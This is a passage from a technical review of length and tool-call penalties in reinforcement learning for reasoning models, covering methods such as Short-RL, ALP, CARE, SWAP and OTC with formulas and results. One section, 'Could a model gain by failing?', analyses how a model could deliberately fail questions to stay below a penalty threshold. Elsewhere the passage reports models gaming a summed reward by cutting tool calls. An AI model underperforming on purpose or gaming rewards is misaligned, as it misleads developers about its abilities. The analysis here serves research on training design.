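The savings were proportionally largest on easy questions. On the easiest of MATH-500's five levels, length fell from 2,814 tokens to 603 and accuracy stayed at 97.7%. On the hardest, length fell from 8,404 tokens to 3,986 and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, a loss of about five questions. That loss may well be noise, because accuracy rose by 1.7 points on MATH-Hard, which has 1,324 problems of similar difficulty.

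The larger doubt is whether ACOER's adjustments prevent collapse, since the published results come from only one ACOER run. One of two runs with the plain correct-only bonus also avoided collapse by the paper's definition. If half of such runs avoid collapse without the adjustments, one successful ACOER run is weak evidence that the adjustments prevent it. The better argument for ACOER is that it kept its accuracy on AIME and OlympiadBench, while accuracy on both fell with the plain bonus.

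### An experiment in which responses got longer

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, made a similar comparison and saw no collapse. Their method, JET (Just-Enough Thinking), shows the model short attempts that it would rarely write by itself. For each question, the model writes three complete responses. The trainer makes three shortened copies of each, cut at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and adds a sentence saying there is enough information to answer. The model then completes each copy with a final answer, which gives a group of 12 responses, nine of them cut short.

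The length reward goes only to right responses. It runs from 0.05 for the longest right response in the group to 1.19 for the shortest, on top of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for format. In one variant, Han and colleagues gave the length reward to wrong responses as well. They also tried other weights for the correct-only version. These are averages over five mathematics tests for a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

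| Length reward | Weight on length | Weight on correctness | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| None | 0 | 0.9 | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| Right responses only | 1.0 | 0.9 | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| Right responses only | 0.9 | 1.0 | 61.8% | 3,243 |
| Right responses only | 1.0 | 1.5 | 62.4% | 4,547 |
| Right responses only | 1.5 | 1.0 | 60.3% | 4,482 |
| All responses | 1.0 | 0.9 | 60.2% | 4,658 |

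When wrong responses were also rewarded for being short, the model's responses were 72% longer than under the matching reward for correct responses only, and 17% longer than with no length reward. A short wrong response can earn as much as a long correct one, and Han and colleagues think this conflicting signal weakens the pressure to shorten correct responses.

If the same length reward applies to all responses, the shortest wrong one does earn more (1.29) than the longest right one (1.05). This should make the model stop early, yet this variant produced the longer responses. For example, if a complete response is right 80% of the time, one cut at a quarter of its length might be right 40% of the time, roughly the proportion that survived such a cut in the pilot study with a larger model. With the length reward on all responses, the short attempt would then average 1.65 and the complete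 one 0.87. With the reward on correct responses only, the averages would be 0.94 and 0.86, so the incentive to stop early would be much weaker.

The other rows suggest that the outcome is unreliable. Raising the weight on length from 1.0 to 1.5, with a nearly unchanged weight on correctness, also produced longer responses than training with no length reward. Han and colleagues explain each case separately, but every explanation involves a model writing more to be right more often. Variation between runs could also explain these cases, and the results for wrong responses are within about 200 tokens of those for two correct-only settings.

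The two studies differ in several ways that bear on collapse:

| | Lee and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1,200 | 100 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000001 |
| Responses per question | 16 complete | 3 complete, 9 cut short |
| Length compared with | A fixed maximum | The shortest and longest right responses |
| Largest bonus for a short right response | 0.3 | 1.19 |

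The number of steps probably matters most. After 200 steps, every run in the $\beta$ comparison still scored at least 86% and wrote more than 4,600 tokens, so a study that stopped at 100 would have shown no problem with any of them. The cut responses also matter, because the trainer, not the model, set where they ended. A reward for stopping early helps at test time only if the model learns to write the stopping sentence unprompted, and it may not have learned to do so in 100 steps with wrong answers also being rewarded.

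## Penalties that switch on only after the model solves the problem reliably

A correct-only penalty depends on whether a single response is right. In some designs, the penalty also depends on how often the model is right, and is weakened or removed when accuracy is low or falling. Short-RL uses accuracy across a whole training batch, and the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) uses accuracy on each question. Models trained with either method were more accurate than models trained without such a condition in at least some tests, but the published formulas give less protection on hard questions than their descriptions suggest.

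### Short-RL

Short-RL, which Yuan and colleagues developed after Moonshot's length reward collapsed in their early-start experiments, keeps Moonshot's formula and adds three conditions. Let $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ be the shortest and longest lengths among the right responses to a question. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the current training batch and $a_{\max}$ the best batch accuracy so far. The length reward is

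$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } \ell_i \le \ell_{\min} + \tau_\ell, \\[2pt] 0.5 - \dfrac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

for right responses when $a \ge a_{\max} - \tau_a$, and 0 in every other case. On logic puzzles the tolerance $\tau_\ell$ was 200 tokens and $\tau_a$ was 0.05. If the best batch so far had an accuracy of 80%, the length reward therefore applies only to batches with at least 75%.

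The tolerance band fixes a weakness of Moonshot's formula, which favors the shortest response even when the lengths are nearly the same. Under Short-RL, correct responses within 200 tokens of the shortest all get the same reward, so a group made up entirely of such responses has no reward differences for GRPO to magnify. But the reward can drop sharply just outside the band. If the correct responses have 1,000, 1,200 and 1,250 tokens, the second gets +0.5 and the third −0.5.

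The accuracy condition withdraws the length reward after accuracy drops from the model's own best so far. Yuan and colleagues describe it as holding back the reward until training has stabilized, but at the first step the current batch is the best so far, so the reward applies even if the model gets nearly everything wrong.

It also doesn't adjust for how hard a question is for the model. In the six-response example, A, B and C get length rewards of +0.5, +0.25 and −0.5 with a 200-token band. At a weight of 1, C scores 0.04 below the group mean, even though half the responses in the group are wrong.

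Noise also affects the condition. Each logic batch had 64 responses, 8 for each of 8 questions. If the responses were independent and the model were right 80% of the time, batch accuracy would vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A lucky batch with 59 correct responses would raise the threshold to 56, which fewer than one batch in ten would reach. So the length reward may often be off just because one earlier batch was easy. This matters less with DeepScaleR, where a batch had 1,024 responses, and Yuan and colleagues saw the length reward apply more often there.

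### What the conditions achieved

The table compares Short-RL, training without a length term, and training with Arora and Zanette's reward at the best of four strengths, as picked by Yuan and colleagues. Each cell gives final accuracy, average tokens per response during training, and tokens per response at the end of training.

| Training recipe | No length term | Arora and Zanette's reward | Short-RL |
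|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-RL (puzzles) | 79%, 1,477, 2,632 | 68%, 772, 843 | 93%, 889, 535 |
| DeepScaleR | 47.2%, 2,523, 3,072 | 35.5%, 1,517, 1,537 | 48.0%, 1,692, 1,700 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0%, 746, 840 | 37.8%, 578, 655 | 42.9%, 660, 670 |
| SimpleRL-Reason | 42.2%, 703, 791 | 32.2%, 492, 532 | 43.9%, 554, 620 |

Short-RL cut the tokens generated during training by 40% on the puzzles and by 12% to 33% on mathematics, a saving that Moonshot's delayed length reward can't provide. On mathematics, the finished models differed from those trained with the delayed reward by at most about 1 point of accuracy and 50 tokens in response length. The main reason to use Short-RL on mathematics is therefore the saving during training. Yuan and colleagues measure that saving in tokens, so the saving in hours may be smaller.

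The 14-point gain on puzzles is harder to explain. Without a length term, responses averaged 2,632 tokens by the end of training, so the 4,096-token limit may have cut some off before they reached an answer.

Arora and Zanette's reward did badly here, but the mathematics runs used it with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Arora and Zanette had rejected. ThinkPrune, which penalizes correct responses that exceed a length limit, was a stronger competitor. With limits chosen to give similar lengths, it lost only 1 to 3 points compared with training without a length term.

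Yuan and colleagues tested the conditions separately on the puzzles. Accuracy was unstable with the first two conditions but not the third. Setting $\tau_a$ to 1, which leaves the length reward on permanently, made responses shorter and less accurate. Setting the band to 0 did the same, while bands of 100, 200 and 300 tokens all worked well. So both additions seem to help, and the accuracy condition needs more careful tuning than the band. The evidence comes from one task, and they expect that both settings may need changing for others.

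Other designs change the penalty's strength gradually. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, argue that fixed penalties are hard to tune and can't adapt as a model's ability changes. Zhu and Li describe Su and Cardie's method as adjusting the penalty coefficient during training according to the model's accuracy. ACOER later used a similar approach.

### ALP: a price that follows the solve rate

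A batch-wide condition can't distinguish an easy question from a hard one. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, instead set a separate price per token for each question. With $p$ the solve rate and $K$ the number of responses in the group, ALP's reward is

$$r = c - \beta\,\ell\,\max\!\left(p, \tfrac{1}{K}\right).$$

The paper's abstract describes the penalty as scaling inversely with the solve rate, but the formula multiplies by the solve rate, so each token is penalized more on easy questions. The printed formula is also unclear about whether "length" means the response's own length or a fixed maximum. It must be the response's own length, as Nohara and colleagues write it, because a fixed maximum would be the same for every response in the group and cancel out.

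ALP applies its length penalty to wrong responses as well as right ones. The penalty's weight is low on hard questions, which is supposed to make this harmless. The weight never falls below $1/K$, so even a question with no right responses carries a small penalty.

The table shows what this does in training for an easy and a hard question, each with eight responses of 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 8,000 tokens. The model usually gets seven or eight right on the easy question and none or one right on the hard one. The table uses $\beta = 10^{-7}$, the value in Xiang and colleagues' main experiments. The last column shows how much higher the GRPO advantage is for a 1,000-token response than for an 8,000-token response when both are right or both are wrong.

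| Question | Right responses | Charge per thousand tokens | Advantage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 8 | 0.0001 | 3.06 |
| Easy | 7 of 8 | 0.0000875 | 0.0019 |
| Hard | 1 of 8 | 0.0000125 | 0.0003 |
| Hard | 0 of 8 | 0.0000125 | 3.06 |

In the two mixed groups, the penalty is seven times larger on the easy question, as intended, but it is so small that length has practically no effect in either group. Nearly all the pressure to shorten responses comes from the other two groups. In those, GRPO cancels the size of the penalty, including its scaling by solve rate, so a question the model never solves gets the same push towards short responses as one it always solves. A question with a 5% solve rate produces an all-wrong group of eight about two-thirds of the time, as often as a question with a 95% solve rate produces an all-right one.

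TRL's constant of 0.0001 in the denominator would soften this, leaving about 70% of the gap in the all-right group and 22% in the all-wrong one. Xiang and colleagues used VeRL instead, so the size of the effect in their runs depends on that library's constant. Setting the minimum penalty to 0 would remove the pressure in all-wrong groups. RLOO would preserve the scaling, but $\beta$ would have to be far larger to have any effect.

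One of Xiang and colleagues' comparisons is consistent with this calculation. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, responses to MATH-500 fell from 2,804 tokens to 679 at $\beta = 10^{-7}$, and to 1,063 at $\beta = 10^{-8}$. The reduction with the weaker penalty was 82% as large. They didn't report the same training without a penalty, so part of the reduction may be due to the 4,096-token window used in both runs.

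### How well ALP saves tokens

Xiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for 100 steps. They then tested it with at most 4,096 tokens per response.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81% | 80% | 2,326 | 646 |
| OlympiadBench | 47% | 51% | 3,309 | 2,107 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 22% | 24% | 3,906 | 2,254 |

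The 4,096-token test limit favors ALP. The original model averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME, so it must have hit the limit on most attempts. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, the same model averaged 8,301 tokens on AIME 2025 and solved 31%. The results show that ALP makes much better use of 4,096 tokens, but not whether it preserves the model's performance with a larger limit.

The limit also affects the evidence that ALP trains the model to reserve tokens for hard questions. After training, the model wrote 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of questions as on the easiest 30%, compared with 2.41 times before. But the original model's responses to hard questions couldn't exceed 4,096 tokens, which lowers its ratio. A model trained with Arora and Zanette's reward, which doesn't use the solve rate as a multiplier, had a ratio of 4.57.

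Xiang and colleagues also counted phrases associated with different kinds of reasoning. Responses shrank to 49% of their original length, and most phrase counts fell roughly in proportion, to between 45% and 52% of their original values. Backtracking phrases fell to 38% and verification phrases to 34%, so both became rarer even relative to the shorter responses. Xiang and colleagues describe the shortening as selective, but these were the only two exceptions.

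### Flash Thinking: counting the right responses

Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, combine scaling by difficulty with a correct-only penalty. Their method, DEPO, adds the following to the reward of a right response:

$$-\alpha\left(1-e^{-\alpha n}\right) z,$$

where $n$ is the number of right responses in the group and $z$ is the standardized length from Arora and Zanette's formula. Wrong responses get no length term, so an all-wrong group creates no pressure to be brief unless some responses hit the length limit.

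With $\alpha = 0.2$ and groups of eight, as in the experiments, the penalty for one standard deviation of extra length is 0.066 if two responses are correct and 0.16 if all eight are. It rises by a factor of 2.4, whereas ALP's would rise by a factor of four. The penalty also depends on group size because the formula uses the number of correct responses instead of their share, so eight correct responses out of 16 would incur the same penalty as eight out of eight.

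A response that exceeds the length limit gets a reward of −1 instead of 0. On its own, this penalty could reinforce guessing. If four responses in a group finish with wrong answers and the other four exceed the limit, GRPO gives the wrong answers an advantage of +1. Tan and colleagues therefore cap the advantage of wrong responses at 0. They also raise any negative advantage of a right response to the smallest positive advantage in its group.

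| Test | Plain GRPO | DEPO | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0%, 9,913 tokens | 52.7%, 6,580 | −34% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.0%, 10,709 | 39.2%, 7,092 | −34% |
| AMC 2023 | 88.1%, 5,613 | 90.5%, 3,215 | −43% |
| MATH500 | 93.4%, 3,527 | 94.4%, 2,318 | −34% |

These results, for a 7-billion-parameter model, don't suggest that the penalty spares hard questions. DEPO shortened responses to AIME and MATH500 by the same proportion, and lost 2 to 3 points on AIME while gaining a point or two on the easier tests. The penalty may vary too little with difficulty to protect hard questions. But DEPO also gives less training weight to text that follows the first correct answer, which could account for much of the shortening.

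### Letting each question set the direction

*To Think or Not to Think* disputes the assumption behind ALP and DEPO that a low solve rate means a question needs more thought. The paper sampled 64 responses per question from untrained Qwen3 models and compared accuracy at different lengths within each question. Length mattered mainly for questions the models solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where accuracy peaked near the average length of a correct response. On the hardest questions, accuracy was low at every length. The comparison covers only lengths the models already produce, so much longer responses might still help.

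The paper's method, CARE (Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation), sorts a group by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. The reward is

$$r = c + d\,\frac{\ell}{L},$$

where $L$ is the maximum length and $d$ is −1 if the shorter half was more accurate, +1 if the longer half was, and 0 if they tied. In the six-response example, the three shortest responses include two right ones and the three longest include one, so $d = -1$ and every response loses reward for length. If B had been wrong, the halves would have tied and the length term would have vanished.

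Groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong always tie, so CARE avoids the cases in which GRPO magnifies ALP's penalty most, without a separate filter. The length term was nonzero in at most 27% of groups for the smallest model and about 20% for the two larger ones, as calculated from the paper's figures on how often smaller samples give the same $d$.

The length term often switches on with little evidence that length and correctness are related. If half of 16 responses are right and length has nothing to do with correctness, the shorter and longer halves will still differ in accuracy 62% of the time by chance, and the term will apply at full strength in one direction or the other. The researchers recomputed $d$ from eight of the 16 responses. When the full group had a nonzero $d$, the smaller sample agreed about 74% of the time. Two independent groups would agree less often, because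 here the smaller sample was part of the larger one. Such errors cancel over many groups, but they add noise to each update. Scaling the term by the size of the accuracy gap, a possible remedy, gave slightly lower average accuracy and longer responses with all three models.

CARE can also reward padding. If a model pads mainly the answers it is sure of, the longer half of each group will be more accurate, and the formula will reward still more length. The researchers saw a related problem when they rewarded length on every question, as later increases in length came with more repetition. When they instead penalized length on every question, the 4-billion-parameter model's responses became shorter and then longer again, mostly because wrong responses got longer. The researchers suspect that the model had lost some of its ability to complete a valid solution.

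Responses stayed shorter with CARE than with plain GRPO. The table gives averages over the AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026 competitions and MATH500.

| Model | Plain GRPO | ALP | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.2%, 9,049 tokens | 42.3%, 9,862 | 43.8%, 8,154 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8%, 7,767 | 54.9%, 7,389 | 57.4%, 6,907 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.6%, 8,371 | 58.8%, 8,292 | 59.6%, 7,707 |

CARE improved accuracy by 1 to 3 points and used 8% to 11% fewer tokens. These gains are modest but consistent across the three models.

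ALP's responses were 9% longer than plain GRPO's with the smallest model and at most 5% shorter with the others. All the GRPO runs had already shortened responses by 22% to 30% compared with the untrained models. Some of the reduction in length that Xiang and colleagues report may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general, although a stronger penalty might have shortened responses more here.

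### Token budgets in Moonshot's later models

An accuracy condition can miss that a model is losing the ability to benefit from thinking longer, because the model may stay accurate at its current length. Moonshot addresses this in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) with Toggle. During reinforcement learning, Toggle alternates between phases in which the model must stay within a token budget and ordinary phases in which it can use many more tokens. Moonshot reports 25% to 30% fewer output tokens with almost no loss of performance.

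Keeping that ability matters if one model has to work at several levels of effort. Moonshot launched the later Kimi K3 with maximum thinking effort as the default and announced that low- and high-effort modes would follow (Kimi, 2026).

### Lucky guesses and noisy solve rates

Lucky guesses make the solve rate overstate the model's ability on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, so ALP penalizes length more on these than on free-response questions that are equally hard for the model to solve without guessing.

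ALP nevertheless handles the earlier four-option question, where 10,000 tokens of thinking raise accuracy from 25% to 45%, better than the correct-only penalty that favored guessing. Suppose ALP's penalty is 0.05 per thousand tokens multiplied by the solve rate, with no division by the standard deviation. The penalty for 10,000 tokens is then 0.125 if every response in the group is a guess, which is less than the 0.20 gain from thinking, and 0.225 if every response uses thinking, which is more. The penalty equals the gain at a solve rate of 40%, when about three-quarters of the responses use thinking. The model would lose some accuracy, but the penalty would shrink as the solve rate fell, which would keep the model from guessing every time.

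Short-RL's length reward clearly favors the guess on this question. If a training set contained only such questions, the accuracy condition would switch the reward off once accuracy fell below 40%, ignoring noise. In a mixed training set, the reward might never switch off. If one question in ten were like this and the model began guessing on all of them, batch accuracy would fall by only 2 points, well within the tolerance.

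CARE would usually reward thinking here. If eight responses guess and eight think, the longer half is more accurate in 73% of groups and the shorter half in 13%. On a question where thinking doesn't help, the errors in $d$ would cancel out, so CARE wouldn't steadily push the model to guess.

Solve rates measured from a few responses are also unreliable. A model that solves a question half the time has a 14% chance of getting at least six of eight responses right. Under ALP, this raises the penalty weight by half or more for that step. Underestimates offset these overestimates when the weight is proportional to the solve rate, but may not when a fixed threshold decides whether any penalty applies.

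### Could a model gain by failing?

A threshold creates another possible shortcut, because a model can earn a higher average reward by staying just below it. For example, if a penalty cuts the reward for a correct response from 1 to 0.5 once the solve rate reaches 80%, a model that is right 79% of the time averages 0.79, while one that is right 90% of the time averages only 0.45.

Ordinary GRPO or RLOO training doesn't push the model to answer wrongly to keep the penalty off. It compares responses within a group, and the penalty is either on or off for the whole group. While it is off, correct responses get higher advantages than wrong ones, so training raises the solve rate towards the threshold. A wrong response gets no extra reward for helping the other responses avoid the penalty. Under ALP, too, being correct adds 1 to a response's reward and increases its own length penalty only slightly.

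A model that understood how its training worked could use this shortcut by failing some questions on purpose to avoid pressure on its reasoning. The shortcut could also arise if developers chose between training runs by their average reward, including the length term. Researchers don't appear to have observed a model holding its accuracy down in this way in any experiment with these penalties. A rise and fall in accuracy around the threshold wouldn't be enough evidence, because the same pattern would appear if the penalty switched on, reduced accuracy and switched off again.

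## Penalties on redundant steps and tool calls

The length penalties described so far depend on how many tokens a response contains, regardless of whether those tokens are useful. Some newer designs try to penalize only redundant text. Others penalize tool calls, such as web searches, because a token count doesn't include the resources they use. Both must distinguish waste from useful work, which is difficult because a model can reach a correct answer by a lucky guess.

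### Text after the first correct answer

An Amazon method penalizes only what a model writes after it first states the right answer. Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues describe it in *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026). The reward is

$$R = R_C - \lambda\, c\,\frac{\ell - \ell_{\text{first}}}{\ell},$$

where $R_C$ is the reward for correctness and format, $c$ is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and $\ell_{\text{first}}$ is the number of tokens up to the first right answer. The weight $\lambda$ is 1. To find the first right answer, the trainer searches the response for the reference answer, using normalized matching so that differences in notation matter less.

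A correct 4,000-token response that first states the correct answer after 2,500 tokens loses 1,500/4,000, or 0.375. An 8,000-token response that first states it after 5,000 tokens loses the same amount, so exploring a hard question at length doesn't increase the penalty. The penalty also excludes the text between a wrong answer and its later correction.

A check therefore lowers the reward only when the first answer was already right, so checks that are likely to help can still raise the average reward. Suppose checking takes up 20% of a response, fixes half of all wrong answers and never spoils a right one. If the first answer is right with probability $q$, the average reward is $q$ without checking and $0.8q + 0.5(1-q)$ with it. Checking is better when $q$ is below about 71%. If the check fixes only a tenth of wrong answers, the threshold drops to 33%.

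The model can also avoid the penalty by checking its work before it states the answer. In one competition problem that Rakotonirina and colleagues show, the last step adds 1 and 115 to get 116. A model could recheck the 115 any number of times before that step without penalty. Adding 2,500 useless tokens before the answer would also cut the penalty in the first example from 0.375 to 0.23.

A lucky early guess has the opposite effect. If a model guesses the right answer after 200 tokens and then uses 3,800 more to derive it, the response loses 0.95, although the derivation is the only reason to trust the answer. A short answer such as 4 might also match a number in the restated question.

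### Results on seven tests

Rakotonirina and colleagues trained on 13,000 mathematics problems. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model to imitate either the shortest right response out of eight or responses without the usual summary before the final answer. The seven tests covered mathematics (MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025), science, everyday knowledge, programming and long documents. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B:

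| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 8,295 |
| Imitating shortest right responses | 69.7% | 7,536 |
| Imitating responses without summaries | 70.1% | 7,475 |
| Reinforcement learning with the penalty | 68.8% | 6,303 |
| Shortest right responses, then the penalty | 69.0% | 6,344 |
| No summaries, then the penalty | 68.7% | 5,918 |

Reinforcement learning with the penalty accounts for most of the reduction in length. It cuts tokens by 24% and lowers accuracy by 1.1 points. The researchers consider the fine-tuning crucial, based on a score that combines accuracy and length. As defined in the paper, that score can't exceed accuracy, yet the 71.6 they report for the untrained model does, so the accuracy and token counts are more reliable.

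The version without summaries saved 50% of tokens on MATH-500 and 45% on the everyday-knowledge questions without losing accuracy. It saved only 8% to 14% on programming and long documents, where accuracy fell by up to 2 points. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it used 40% fewer tokens on average, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

The researchers also tried cutting the untrained model's responses at the first right answer, which requires knowing that answer. On both AIME tests, the trained models were more accurate than this baseline and used fewer tokens, so training probably also shortened text that the penalty doesn't cover, either before the first right answer or in wrong responses. Possible causes include the token limit and GRPO's averaging over each response.

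### Spreading the penalty over steps

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li et al., 2026) introduces SWAP, a method that penalizes each part of a response according to how little progress it makes. SWAP splits the chain of thought into at most 25 steps of about 350 tokens. After step $k$, the trainer computes $L_k$, the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the right answer. The step's gain is $g_k = L_k - L_{k-1}$.

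If a right response is longer than the median right response in its group, the total penalty $P$ is the excess as a fraction of the median. Each step receives a share $w_k$ proportional to $e^{-g_k/\tau}$, so steps with small or negative gains bear most of it. The step's reward is

$$r_k = \Delta_k - P\,w_k,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the amount by which $L_k$ exceeds its previous best, or 0 if it doesn't.

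In an invented example, a response has 1,400 tokens and its group's median is 1,000, so $P = 0.4$. The answer is a single token, the model assigns it a probability of 5% at the start, and $\tau$ is 1.

| Step | Chance of right answer afterwards | Share of penalty | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the problem | 8% | 21% | +0.42 |
| 2. Solves it | 61% | 5% | +1.98 |
| 3. Doubts the result | 37% | 56% | −0.22 |
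| 4. Confirms it | 67% | 19% | +0.03 |

The trainer then standardizes these rewards across all the steps of the group's correct responses. For each token, it sums the standardized rewards for that token's step and every later step, multiplies the sum by 0.3, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Incorrect responses get only the ordinary advantage.

Standardizing the rewards creates a second length penalty. The average step reward in the example is 0.55, so if the group's other steps are similar, steps 1, 3 and 4 all end up with negative values. Each additional low-value step lowers the total, even in a response shorter than the median.

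Li, Li and colleagues tested several variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests.

| Variant | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Length penalty on the whole response, no step rewards | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Step rewards without a length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Step rewards, penalty spread evenly | 53.4% | 4,676 |
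| SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Most of the accuracy gain appeared without any explicit length penalty. Weighting the penalty by progress saved another 25% of tokens compared with spreading it evenly. A stronger even penalty might have reached the same length, but the comparison doesn't include one.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, SWAP raised accuracy from 64.2% to 66.8% and cut token use from 8,283 to 4,072. LASER-D, which sets a length target by difficulty, reached 66.7% with 4,573 tokens. LC-R1, an earlier method that combines a length reward with a reward for removing text after the solution, lowered accuracy to 61.9% and used 4,959 tokens.

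The results depend heavily on where the steps begin and end. With steps of 150 tokens, the smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 83.6% instead of 86.5%. With steps of 650, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 33.9% to 29.0% and its responses grew from 4,915 tokens to 7,658. A step's measured value therefore depends partly on how the response is divided. If a step contains a lucky guess at the right answer, the measure also credits that step with the jump in the probability of a correct answer and assigns little value to the derivation that follows. A step that rules out a wrong approach may be necessary even if it doesn't raise that probability at all.

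### Multiplying correctness by a tool factor

Many models can search the web or run code while they reason. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, reward them for reaching a right answer with few such calls. The reward is

$$R = \alpha\cdot r_{\text{tool}}\cdot r_{\text{correct}},$$

with $\alpha = 1$. For a response with $m$ calls and a limit of $C$, the PPO version uses

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \cos\frac{\pi m}{2m + C},$$

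which falls from 1 with no calls to 0.5 at the limit. The GRPO version compares $m$ with $n$, the fewest calls in any right response found so far for the question. If $n$ is 0, it uses the same cosine. Otherwise its formula simplifies to $\sin\frac{\pi m}{m+n}$, which is highest when $m = n$.

A wrong answer scores 0 however few tool calls it makes, as with the multiplied length rewards described earlier. Adding the two terms instead would give a wrong answer credit for making few calls. The table uses the cosine with a limit of four calls.

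| Response | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no calls | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, three calls | 0 | 0.59 |
| Right, no calls | 1 | 2 |
| Right, three calls | 0.59 | 1.59 |

Suppose the model is right 2% of the time without searching and 40% of the time after three searches. Under the sum, answering at once averages a reward of 1.02 and searching averages 0.99, so the model gets more reward by guessing. Under the product, answering at once averages 0.02 and searching averages 0.24. Wang, Qian and colleagues report in a footnote that models trained with the sum raised their reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

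The product loses this protection if $r_{\text{correct}}$ also includes a reward for correct formatting, which the method allows. With a format reward of 0.2, a correctly formatted wrong answer earns 0.2 with no tool calls and 0.12 with three.

Addition is not always harmful, though. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) subtracts a penalty only for calls beyond a budget based on the number in a reference solution. A wrong answer with no calls then gains nothing over one that stays within the budget. If every call costs something, *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) proves that answering directly has the higher expected reward whenever the best tool's accuracy gain is below

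$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{cost}}\, C_{\min}}{1+\eta}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{cost}}C_{\min}$ is the smallest penalty for a tool call and $\eta$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. If the call penalty is 0.1, the tool must raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 10 percentage points to offset it when wrong answers score 0, or by 5 points when they score −1.

Wang, Qian and colleagues compared OTC with Search-R1 and ToRL, which train models to search and to run code without charging for calls. These are results for 7-billion-parameter models, with average calls per question:

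| Test | Tool | No tool factor | OTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 44.9%, 3.28 calls | 44.6%, 1.04 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 38.0%, 3.74 | 38.3%, 1.46 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 36.7%, 2.1 | 36.7%, 0.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 26.7%, 2.1 | 23.3%, 0.8 |

The model made 61% to 68% fewer tool calls with little change in accuracy. Part of the reduction on the search tests may come from the prompt, which the researchers changed to tell the model to search only when necessary. Accuracy fell more for a 3-billion-parameter model, from 40.3% to 35.5% on NQ with the PPO version.

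*AdaTIR* (2026) criticizes OTC for a 14.2% relative drop in accuracy when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use code. That matches the fall from 23.3% to 20.0% in OTC's own results, a difference of one question. *AdaTIR*'s method, which accounts for difficulty, made 44.4% fewer tool calls than its baseline on AIME 2024 and scored 6.6 points higher, or about two questions.

Wang, Qian and colleagues also measure tool productivity, the number of right answers per call. A model that searches too little can score higher on this measure. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that need several facts, the GRPO version scored 25.0% while averaging 0.78 calls per question, and the PPO version scored 39.1% with 1.83. The GRPO version is about 50% more productive but answers far fewer questions correctly.

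### When lucky answers make necessary calls look wasteful

OTC's GRPO version treats the fewest tool calls in any correct response as the number the question needs. If one response without tool calls is correct by luck, that number becomes 0, and later responses that needed a call lose reward for making it.

In *Translate-R1*, Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to decide when to call a translator. The model handled widely used languages well by itself but needed the tool for rarer ones. Once it got a few answers right without translating, the penalty on tool calls also applied to necessary ones, so the model called the translator less and eventually stopped using it.

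Their remedy penalizes calls only if at least $K$ of the group's responses without the tool are right. Suppose four responses without the tool are random guesses among four options. At least one is right 68% of the time, but at least three are right only 5% of the time, so with $K = 3$ lucky guesses would rarely trigger the penalty. The table compares this rule with OTC and with a flat penalty on every call, whether or not the answer is right. The second column comes from training without the tool.

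| Task | No tool | Flat charge | OTC | Gated charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, high-resource languages | 78.8 | 82.0 | 82.7 | 80.7 |
| Questions, low-resource languages | 54.0 | 48.7 | 50.2 | 74.5 |
| Mathematics, low-resource languages | 28.0 | 51.5 | 42.2 | 61.2 |

The gate lowered scores by up to 2 points where the model rarely needed translation and raised them by 10 to 26 points where it did. Overall, the gated model matched the reward of a model that could translate freely, at 66% of the tool cost.

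Luck may not fully explain OTC's poor result. If Jayarao and colleagues set $C$ to their limit of two calls, as OTC's developers would have, a single call multiplies the reward by 0.71. If we take the gated model's score of 0.745 as the accuracy with translation, one call on a low-resource question earns an average reward of $0.745 \times 0.71 = 0.53$, slightly less than the 0.54 for answering without translation. The penalty alone would then favor skipping the tool. In mathematics, the average reward is 0.43 with one call and 0.28 without, so the penalty doesn't explain the loss there. Changing the penalty's strength didn't help, possibly because the researchers' training method, like GRPO, rescales rewards within each group.

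*ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains models to check scientific claims, also uses an OTC-style factor. The factor is based on the fewest calls in the current group, so a lucky answer affects only that group. However, lucky answers are more likely because the answer is a label. As with length penalties, timing also matters. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong tool penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help.

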